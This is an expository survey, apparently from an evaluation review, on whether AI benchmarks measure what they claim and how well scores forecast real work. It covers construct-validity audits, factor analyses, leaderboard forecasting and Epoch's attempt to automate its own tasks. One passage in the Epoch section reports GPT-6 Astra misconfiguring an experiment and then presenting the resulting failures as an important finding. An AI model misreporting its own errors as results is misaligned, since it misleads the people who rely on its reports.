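*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It builds a profile from ten broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, describing tasks for each and awarding up to 10 points per ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
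|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

AGI requires a total of 100, which a system can reach only with full marks on every ability. Any lower total is an equally weighted average, so a high score in mathematics can offset a low score in memory. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 zero instead of 57, because it scored zero for storing memories.

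Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and economically valuable specialised know-how, and say that the total score does not directly predict automation. Like Freiesleben, they start from a theory of human abilities, which may not fit AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that neither their definition nor Chollet's settles whether success on tasks set by others is enough, or whether a generally intelligent system must also choose its own goals.

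### Does an evaluation need a theory of capability?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before interpreting any score. This is easy for an algorithm that detects a rare disease, because its purpose is clear. But a general benchmark question may require factual recall, language and several kinds of reasoning, and one can't tell from a higher total which of them improved.

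They describe several theories that evaluators could adopt. Classical test theory treats capability as average performance, and each observed score as that average plus random error. Item response theory assumes a single underlying ability and gives each question its own difficulty, much as Epoch does for whole benchmarks. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills and specify which skills each question needs. A fourth kind of model adds links between the skills.

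To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the same results, from seven open language models on eight tasks with many rewordings. One Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but received a lower ability estimate on one of them because its questions were easier. The language models' social reasoning also looked much better under the model with linked skills than under the diagnostic model. Under the diagnostic model, poor movie recommendations could be due only to weak social reasoning, while under the model with linked skills they could be partly due to weak knowledge of the world.

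One objection is that no adequate theory exists yet, and Jo and Wilson concede much of this. Their theories come from the study of people, and all assume that errors are random once ability is taken into account. Language models break that assumption, because a change of wording or format can shift their performance systematically. Similarly, response times reflect thinking in people, but in most AI systems they depend largely on hardware and network delays, which is a problem for the speed category of Hendrycks and colleagues. Jo and Wilson also ask what it would mean for a problem to be intrinsically difficult for an AI system. A sceptic could add that a wrong map of skills produces wrong diagnoses that look more scientific than a plain average.

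Some researchers would rather do without such theories. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that benchmarks historically reported success in practical applications, not general cognitive ability. Developers may not care what a score measures if it helps them improve their systems or predicts failures after release. Jo and Wilson accept these uses but reply that using a plain average already assumes a theory, in which every question is equally informative and differences in wording cancel out. Stating that theory takes little effort and warns readers who want to use the score for something else.

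The objection applies more strongly to some meanings of general capability than to others. An evaluator can define an average today by listing tasks, weights and scoring rules, without any theory of how models think. Evaluators who make claims about a single cause or a profile of abilities need an account of why systems succeed, and those who make claims about learning efficiency need an account of what the systems knew beforehand. When that account is missing, Jo and Wilson suggest analysing the same results under several plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions change.

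## Whether AI benchmarks measure the abilities they name

Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state what they mean by a capability before they interpret a score. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially revised a test for language models and found that 78.2% defined what the test was meant to measure. Far fewer gave reasons to believe that the scores measured it.

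### An audit of 445 benchmarks

The auditors began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

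Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and the auditors' standard was fairly generous. A paper could qualify by using real coding problems or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability, which is the minimum for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

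Nearly every paper had a weakness. Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested notions such as "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 42.6% took at least some of their questions from an existing benchmark, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. The auditors use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show what can go wrong with borrowed questions. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Scores on them may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model handles larger numbers.

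Benchmark scores can also depend on abilities the benchmark isn't supposed to measure. In the audit, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format that is itself difficult for some models. The auditors consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for testing that skill. Its creators also present it as a test of informal reasoning, but a model can fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes a calculation error. Models also do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

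The audit has limits. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement on the 46 that two people coded was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The audit also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. More importantly, the auditors judged what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be a good measure even if its authors never discuss validity. Checking whether a benchmark is a good measure requires looking at how models score on it.

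### A grid of traits and methods

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a design that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. In the original design, researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods and arrange all the correlations in a grid. For example, if they test both reasoning and knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and again with open questions that another language model marks, they have four tests and six correlations between them.

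Two reasoning tests should correlate strongly even if their formats differ, and more strongly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. If a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate strongly just because both are multiple choice, their scores partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

Let every score depend on an ability, a format and error, with abilities and formats all uncorrelated. Multiplying the shared loadings, as for tests T and P, gives these correlations:

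| Pair of tests | Ability 0.8, format 0.3 | Ability 0.3, format 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Different ability, different format | 0 | 0 |

Someone who ran only the multiple-choice tests could not properly tell the two columns apart. In the right-hand column, a multiple-choice reasoning test would predict multiple-choice knowledge scores quite well but would hardly predict reasoning scores in another format.

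Real abilities are probably related. If every test in the left-hand column also loaded 0.5 on a general ability, each correlation would rise by 0.25, to 0.89, 0.34 and 0.25. The differences between the rows would not change, and they are the evidence about whether the tests measure separate abilities.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues collected answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities and 39 about safety. The models came from 31 families, and those with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The researchers labeled each benchmark as measuring, for example, reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, based mostly on its creators' description or on an earlier classification. They then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in a similar order.

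They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the mid-ranked one. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories. They instructed models to reply with a single word, but the answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 models got all of these wrong.

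Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed with each other as well as those with the same label did. Excluding summarization, which was distinct, the average correlation was about the same within labels as between them. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" predicted the ranking of models on another reasoning benchmark no better than on a test of knowledge.

A second analysis used answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which of them were correct. They did this once with one ability estimate per model and once with a separate estimate for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate estimates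 should predict noticeably better.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate estimates |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped less than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42.

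Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that those with the same label often correlated only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some correlations were close to zero or negative. "Bias" may cover several things that needn't correlate, and Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made.

#### The effect of format

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race, which allowed something close to a proper grid of benchmarks and types of bias. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, correlations within a benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than those between benchmarks. A model's score depended much more on how the benchmark posed and scored its questions than on which group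 they were about.

Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of format and label across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into three formats, which were multiple choice, short answers that a program checks against a key, and free answers that a language model judges. In a regression predicting how well two benchmarks agree, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they used only two formats, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the one for a shared label fell to −0.058.

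This is weaker evidence than the bias result. In these three groups, every benchmark that a language model judged was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark used another format, multiple choice. The regression could therefore barely separate the effect of the judge from the effect of asking about refusal. Still, the multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, which suggests that format affects the rankings.

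#### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just tend to draw conclusions that a text doesn't support.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had earlier reported that accuracy on BBQ correlated with reasoning scores in an older set of models. Desai and colleagues tested this directly and found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% CI 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model, and report BBQ's separate bias score less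 often. A company could therefore improve its published result by making the model reason better, without changing how the model treats people.

#### How far the results go

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are a weak point. Benchmark developers often describe vaguely what they are trying to measure, so two "reasoning" tests may give conflicting results because one is faulty or because they are based on different ideas of reasoning. Some good measures also combine things that need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five separate signs.

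The analysis also doesn't account for a dominant general ability that may affect nearly every score. As in the grid, such an ability would raise correlations within and between labels alike, so it can't easily explain why the difference was zero. But benchmarks may depend on it to different degrees, which could hide a small difference.

The researchers' test procedure may also have made reasoning and knowledge harder to tell apart. They normally limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so most models had no room to write out their working. This may make a reasoning test behave more like a test of recall than it would in ordinary use. They also counted refusals as wrong answers whenever the question had a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, so its low score on that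 benchmark mostly reflects refusals rather than ignorance.

The results seem to hold for both older and newer models. When the researchers split the models at October 2024 and repeated the analysis on each half, eight of the nine main results held in both. The ninth pointed in the same direction but was too uncertain to confirm with only half the models. The gap between the effects of format and label was larger among the newer models.

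### How many abilities the scores reveal

If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't match the pattern of scores, researchers can use factor analysis to derive groupings from the scores alone. They have applied this method to very different collections of models.

| Study | Models | Tests | How they settled the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | A balance of fit and simplicity | 3 related factors |
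| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A theory of human abilities, then revision | 1 general and 1 narrower factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Comparison with random data | 5 factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Size of each factor, and 85% of variance | 8 factors |

Burnell and colleagues studied models from the GPT-3 generation, so their work is mainly of historical interest. They identified three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (here, predicting the next word). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and they concluded that capabilities "are not monolithic". However, with 29 models and 27 tests, the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards. The factors were also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51.

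In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) sorted twelve tests on theoretical grounds into four human abilities (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge) and expected the scores to group the same way. The four-ability model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with one general factor and a smaller factor for reading and specialised knowledge combined did fit, once they allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

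Their correlations also show that some labels fit poorly. They had classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, as a reasoning test, along with two sets of arithmetic problems. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with those sets, compared with 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as a reading test, and 0.83 to 0.86 with the three knowledge tests.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors and, with help from two language models, gave them names such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". Some of the groupings did not follow subject or format. Two question-answering tests, TriviaQA and GPQA, fell under different factors, while a set of arithmetic problems shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic and summary tests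 both demand exactness. They may be right, but people can easily think of an explanation for almost any grouping after seeing it.

#### Why the number depends on the rule

The factor counts of three, two, five and eight are less contradictory than they look. Suppose there are twelve benchmarks, three each in mathematics, coding, law and medicine, and that they correlate at 0.8 within a field and 0.6 across fields. These correlations would arise if every benchmark loaded 0.77 on a general factor and 0.45 on a factor for its own field.

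An analyst who didn't know this would first divide the total variance into components, each accounting for as much of the remaining variance as possible. If every benchmark contributes 1 unit of variance, the total is 12. The first component, the general tendency for a model to do well on everything, has a size (or eigenvalue) of 8.0. The next three, which contrast the fields with each other, each have a size of 0.8, and the last eight each have a size of 0.2.

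These correlations can yield one, four or five dimensions, depending on the method. One common rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1, since a smaller component accounts for less variance than a single benchmark does. That rule would keep one component here, as would comparison with random data, given enough models. Another rule keeps as many components as it takes to reach 85% of the variance. It would keep four, because the first accounts for 67% and each of the next three adds almost 7%. An analyst who suspected the true structure and fitted a model with a general factor and four field factors would report five factors.

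Rotation can also hide the general factor. With four components, the analyst can rotate the solution (choose a different but mathematically equivalent set of axes) so that each factor matches one field, namely mathematics, coding, law or medicine. The general factor then appears only as a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of these four. Maimon and colleagues assume that their factors are uncorrelated, so a general factor in their data would have to be spread across the eight. Their result is therefore not evidence against a general factor, and they explicitly don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

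The choice of tests has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed, so their factor analysis could not have found those abilities.

### What the common factor might be

Whatever number of factors they find, the studies agree that models that do well on one test mostly do well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 for Burnell and colleagues, 0.64 for Kearns, 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac, and 0.79 for Zhu. Among people, the average for a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

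Part of the difference comes from the tests. A language model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes its scores very reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also more alike than those in a full human test battery.

#### Intelligence or achievement

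Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence. Gignac and another colleague had argued that intelligence shows in solving new problems, whereas language models are trained on an enormous amount of text that resembles the tests. On that view, the factor might be general achievement, more like a pupil's average grade than an IQ score.

A common factor across benchmarks can't show whether they measure ability or achievement, because achievement tests have one too. Deary and colleagues found a common factor in the exam results of children in England, and it was closely related to the common factor from an ability test. But those children had all had roughly the same years of schooling, whereas models differ greatly in what their developers trained them to do, so the two factors may be less closely related in models.

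Ilić and Gignac mention a test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two champions. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for a computer to take. At the first level, programmers could add data and methods to suit the tests, while at the second the computer could use only what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think current models have arguably met the second level to some extent, since developers are not supposed to train on benchmarks. They also note that models often fail to carry over what they have learned to other tasks, and make errors that even people of below-average ability would avoid.

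#### Size

Kearns argued that the common factor is largely a proxy for model size, but the results limit how far this can be true. Across 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, size alone accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the set. If the sets had nothing in common except size, even the two most dependent on it would correlate at only about 0.52, and most pairs would correlate much less. The average correlation was actually 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

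Kearns also reported one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the explained variance in a model that assumed a straight-line relation between ability and score. In a model that included size and assumed an S-shaped relation, that factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the S-shape but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the S-shape seems to have caused the split, and including size made hardly any difference. Kearns's model forecast the held-out scores with a lower average squared error than the rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

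A correlation of 0.48 among models of the same size still has several possible explanations. Models of equal size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text. Many models on public leaderboards are also lightly modified copies of others, so the 4,395 models are not all independent cases. Ilić and Gignac removed about 85% of their original sample for this reason, while Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

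#### Shared training practice

Developers train on much of the same public text, copy each other's successful methods and try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. This could produce a common factor even if models had no general ability. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common except that a model's level in each correlates 0.85 with the overall effort its developer put into training. Any two skills will then correlate at 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), and factor analysis will find one strong factor, which is the developers' effort. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about the common factor in human test scores, which some explain by many overlapping processes instead of a single cause.

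All three explanations predict that most benchmarks will correlate positively. In their simplest forms, they differ about less ordinary comparisons:

| If the common factor is mainly | Scores among models of equal size | Scores on tasks unrelated to anything developers train for |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Still correlate | Correlate with the benchmarks |
| Size | Hardly correlate | Correlate, if size helps with them |
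| Shared training practice | Still correlate | Hardly correlate |

The 0.48 that Kearns found is evidence against size as the whole explanation, but it is consistent with either of the other two. Testing the last column would distinguish between those two. None of these four studies did so, because they all used published benchmarks that developers know about.

Burnell and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the next-word factor (−0.50). If a single general capability lay behind both factors, one would expect a change in training that improved one to improve the other. Because the study covered only 29 models and ran no experiment, the result is only a hint that some training choices improve one ability at the expense of another.

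### One try or several

A benchmark can also mislead by leaving out how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If the first always fails on the same 3% and always gets the rest right, it will still score 97% when it has to be right on five tries in a row. If the second has a 97% chance of success on every question, and the tries are independent, it will score only about 86% (0.97⁵).

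Small changes of wording can expose this kind of inconsistency. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically changed scores. *Measuring what Matters* notes that a human exam is unlikely to ask the same question in several phrasings, and suggests that benchmarks for language models should do so.

Which figure matters depends on what the score is supposed to mean. If "can do this kind of task" means succeeding on an average attempt, the imaginary model has almost mastered these questions. If it means what people usually mean when they say a colleague can read a clock, occasional failures on trivial variants count against the model, and a single-try score leaves part of the ability untested.

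## How well benchmark scores forecast other work

Someone who only wants a forecast can ignore doubts about what a benchmark measures, as long as the forecast is accurate. But people can use benchmark scores to forecast different things. A developer could use a model's FrontierCode score to predict its score on another benchmark, such as OSWorld. The developer could also try to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem it hasn't seen, or how many of its fixes a company's engineers will accept over the next six months.

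Only the forecast about the engineers concerns predictive validity in the full sense, because their decisions are the only outcome that is not a test result. Benchmarks tend to share features that ordinary work lacks, such as complete instructions and checkable answers. One benchmark may predict another partly because of these features, and then fail to predict work. But forecasts between benchmarks are much easier to check, since both sets of scores are often public.

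### From one benchmark to another

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of eight models on both the new version and version 1.1, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.94. Seven of the models moved by at most one place in the ranking, while SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth. The average score fell from 48.5% to 28.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 9 points and Kimi K3 lost more than 26. The old version was therefore a very good guide to which models would do best on the new one, but a bad guide to their actual scores.

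Terminal-Bench, which gives models tasks to complete by typing commands, was less consistent. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on two versions of it. SWE-2 led on version 2.1 with 92.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9%. On version 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. The correlation between scores on the two versions is 0.64, or only 0.32 without the weakest model, SWE-1.7. FrontierCode 1.1 predicts Terminal-Bench 4 scores better than version 2.1 does, with a correlation of 0.86 with SWE-1.7 included and 0.78 without it. One likely reason is that six of the seven models scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1, so their scores differed too little to predict much. With so few models, none of these correlations is precise.

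Zhu ran a larger study of how well scores on some benchmarks forecast scores on others, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The study counts a model at each reasoning or effort setting as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The other four imitate paid work, so Zhu calls them economic benchmarks. They are GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent deals with a simulated customer and has to leave a database in the correct state.

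Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that the others don't. One test was for a separate economic factor in the correlations, and the other was whether several factors predict economic scores better than a plain average does. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data, and reports that two of the four hypotheses failed.

#### No separate economic factor

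The rule for counting factors keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, above the required 1.79. The second was 0.91, below the required 1.57, so the rule kept only one factor.

A single factor could appear just because newer models are better at nearly everything. To check this, Zhu extracted three factors, since the first factor's share can't be measured when there is only one. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks had in common, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the pass mark of 15, but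 the miss means little because the drop's 95% confidence interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7.

The counting rule still kept only one factor after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test. In the three-factor version, all four loaded mainly on the same factor, at 0.50 to 1.01. However, a set of hard terminal tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding also loaded on it, at 0.82, as did a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, at 0.69. The knowledge test's loading makes the factor hard to describe as economic, and Zhu treats the pattern only as a hypothesis for later work.

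#### A small gain from several factors

To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, always fitting the method on four-fifths of the configurations and testing it on the remaining fifth. Each row of the table shows the average result across the four economic benchmarks for the statistical method that performed best in that row.

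| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| Three factors from the other scores | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

The plain average forecasts well, and it explains more than half of the variance that release date and scale leave unexplained. Three factors forecast only slightly better than the average, though the improvement is probably not due to chance. They reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. The gain was clear for three of the four benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench. It was about the same size when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

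Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index limited to software engineering. Someone who chose between the two for coding work using only the general index would have picked the model that scored lower on coding.

However, Zhu's gain depends on the statistical method. The three factors predicted better than the average with two kinds of linear regression, but much worse with two methods that use decision trees, which group models by whether a score is above or below a threshold. With those methods, the factors raised the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23. Zhu gives the linear results more weight because they were more accurate with either the factors or the average as input. That is reasonable, since 96 cases are few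 for learning thresholds. But the plan did not specify which method would decide the question, so the result deserves somewhat less confidence than its narrow interval suggests.

#### Why the two tests disagree

Both results can be correct. In the invented battery of twelve benchmarks in mathematics, coding, law and medicine, for example, scores correlate at 0.8 within a field and 0.6 across fields. A comparison with random data would keep only the general factor and miss the four field factors.

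Suppose an analyst wants to predict scores on one of the law benchmarks. The average of the other eleven benchmarks explains 60% of the variance, and a regression that gives extra weight to the other two law benchmarks explains 73%. The field factors improve the forecast even though they are too small for the counting rule to detect.

Zhu also attributes the disagreement to sample size, arguing that 96 configurations are too few for the structural test but enough for the predictive one. This explains only part of the disagreement. Testing more models would lower the threshold for keeping a second factor, because the eigenvalues of random data all move towards 1 as the sample grows. But the observed second eigenvalue was 0.91, so if the correlations stayed the same, the rule would still keep only one factor from the unadjusted scores, however many models were tested.

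The predictive test also did not show that economic benchmarks are special. Using three factors improved the forecasts for the other eight benchmarks too, by slightly more on average (0.048). When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the predictors and may have produced much of the gain. Zhu mentions that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

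Both tests also use scores from only one leaderboard, where a single company runs every benchmark with the same software. Prediction was most accurate for GDPval, where three factors explained 88% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.94 between predicted and actual scores. If GDPval scores correlated at 0.5 with the value of a model's work to some firm, the predicted scores' correlation with that value could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.77, by the formula for the limits on a third correlation.

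Even on GDPval, some models scored far from the forecast. Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than a standard deviation higher than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among those that fell well short. Such errors matter most to buyers choosing among current models, because they can't rely on newer models usually being better. Zhu recommends that these buyers compare only models released at about the same time.

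### From benchmarks to unseen tasks

An average score gives the same forecast for every task, so it can't help someone decide which tasks to give a model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict success task by task, using a method called ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels"). Their study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026.

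The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand that a task can make. Examples in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) include attention, reasoning and how unusual a task is. An automated procedure uses the rubrics to rate each question. The researchers then look at how a model's success changes as each demand rises, which gives a profile of the model's abilities on the same scales. To forecast success on a new question, they rate its demands and compare them with the profile.

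For example, suppose the scales run from 0 to 5, and a model usually succeeds when a task demands no more than level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in legal knowledge. The model should be able to solve a logic puzzle rated 3 for reasoning and 0 for legal knowledge, but it will probably fail a contract question rated 1 for reasoning and 4 for legal knowledge. A single capability score would have to treat one of these tasks as harder for every model. Profiles can also represent a model with more legal knowledge and weaker reasoning, which could answer the contract question but fail the puzzle.

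Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They compared its forecasts of whether a model would succeed with those of two kinds of "black-box" predictor, whose forecasts come without an explanation. One kind used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text of a question. The other was a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, to make the forecasts. The demand ratings gave better forecasts than either, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not used to fit the predictors.

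The advantage on new benchmarks is the most impressive part of the result, because a predictor that has only learned which questions resemble one another should do well on familiar material but lose accuracy on new material. The demand ratings seem to capture something that also helps predict performance on unfamiliar questions.

#### Do the scales name real abilities?

Good forecasts show that the ratings help predict which questions a model will fail, but not that the 18 scales correspond to 18 abilities or that each scale has the right name. Suppose a model fails questions only because it lacks knowledge, but questions that demand a lot of knowledge also tend to demand a lot of reasoning. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the reasoning rating alone will explain 81% as much of the variation in failures as the knowledge rating does. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the model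 reasons poorly.

New benchmarks can expose this mistake only if they separate the demand for knowledge from the demand for reasoning. A quiz of obscure but simple facts, for example, would rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning. If new benchmarks mostly combine the two demands in the same way as the old ones, forecasts based on the wrong explanation will still be good.

The scales may work mainly because they add up to a good measure of difficulty. They would be evidence of separate abilities only if the 18 ratings predicted success clearly better than a single difficulty rating, and if models differed in their relative strengths as well as their overall level. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the profiles did show distinct strengths and weaknesses, which varied with a model's size, family and way of reasoning. It would be more convincing if researchers rewrote questions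 to demand more knowledge but no more reasoning, and found that success fell by the amount the knowledge profile predicts.

The method helps settle a dispute about one construct, reasoning. Some studies had found that language models can reason and others that they can't. Zhou and colleagues concluded that both groups were partly right, because the studies' tests demanded very different levels of reasoning. A model that passes one test and fails another may have a level of reasoning ability between those the two tests require. Zhou and colleagues also found that common benchmarks often test abilities they were not designed to test. Desai and colleagues found the same using a different method.

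### From benchmarks to actual work

Epoch AI has used its own employees' work as a criterion. Hong reported that all six models in the November 2026 test fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

An earlier round of the same project tested six models on 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

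In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Most benchmarks need answers that are easy to grade, so they probably contain too much clearly defined work to forecast how well models will do when judgement is needed.

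Basic charts were the one clear success in the same project. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. The remaining tasks are ones that models hadn't yet mastered, which makes the overall result look a little worse for the models than it would with the chart task included.

Partial scores like 65% are a poor guide to how much work a model can take over. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others:

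| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will fail several of them at once. But the table shows how scores can rise steadily for years while few tasks become acceptable, before many more do soon afterwards.

Epoch's results also don't show that its index has a low validity coefficient. If every model fails to meet the employee standard, the outcome doesn't vary, so its correlation with the index can't be calculated. The index might still correctly rank models by how much editing their work needs. Consistent with this, both leaders in the October test were near the top of the index. But the results do rule out treating a top place on the index as a sign that a model can do the job.

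#### Whether maintainers would merge the code

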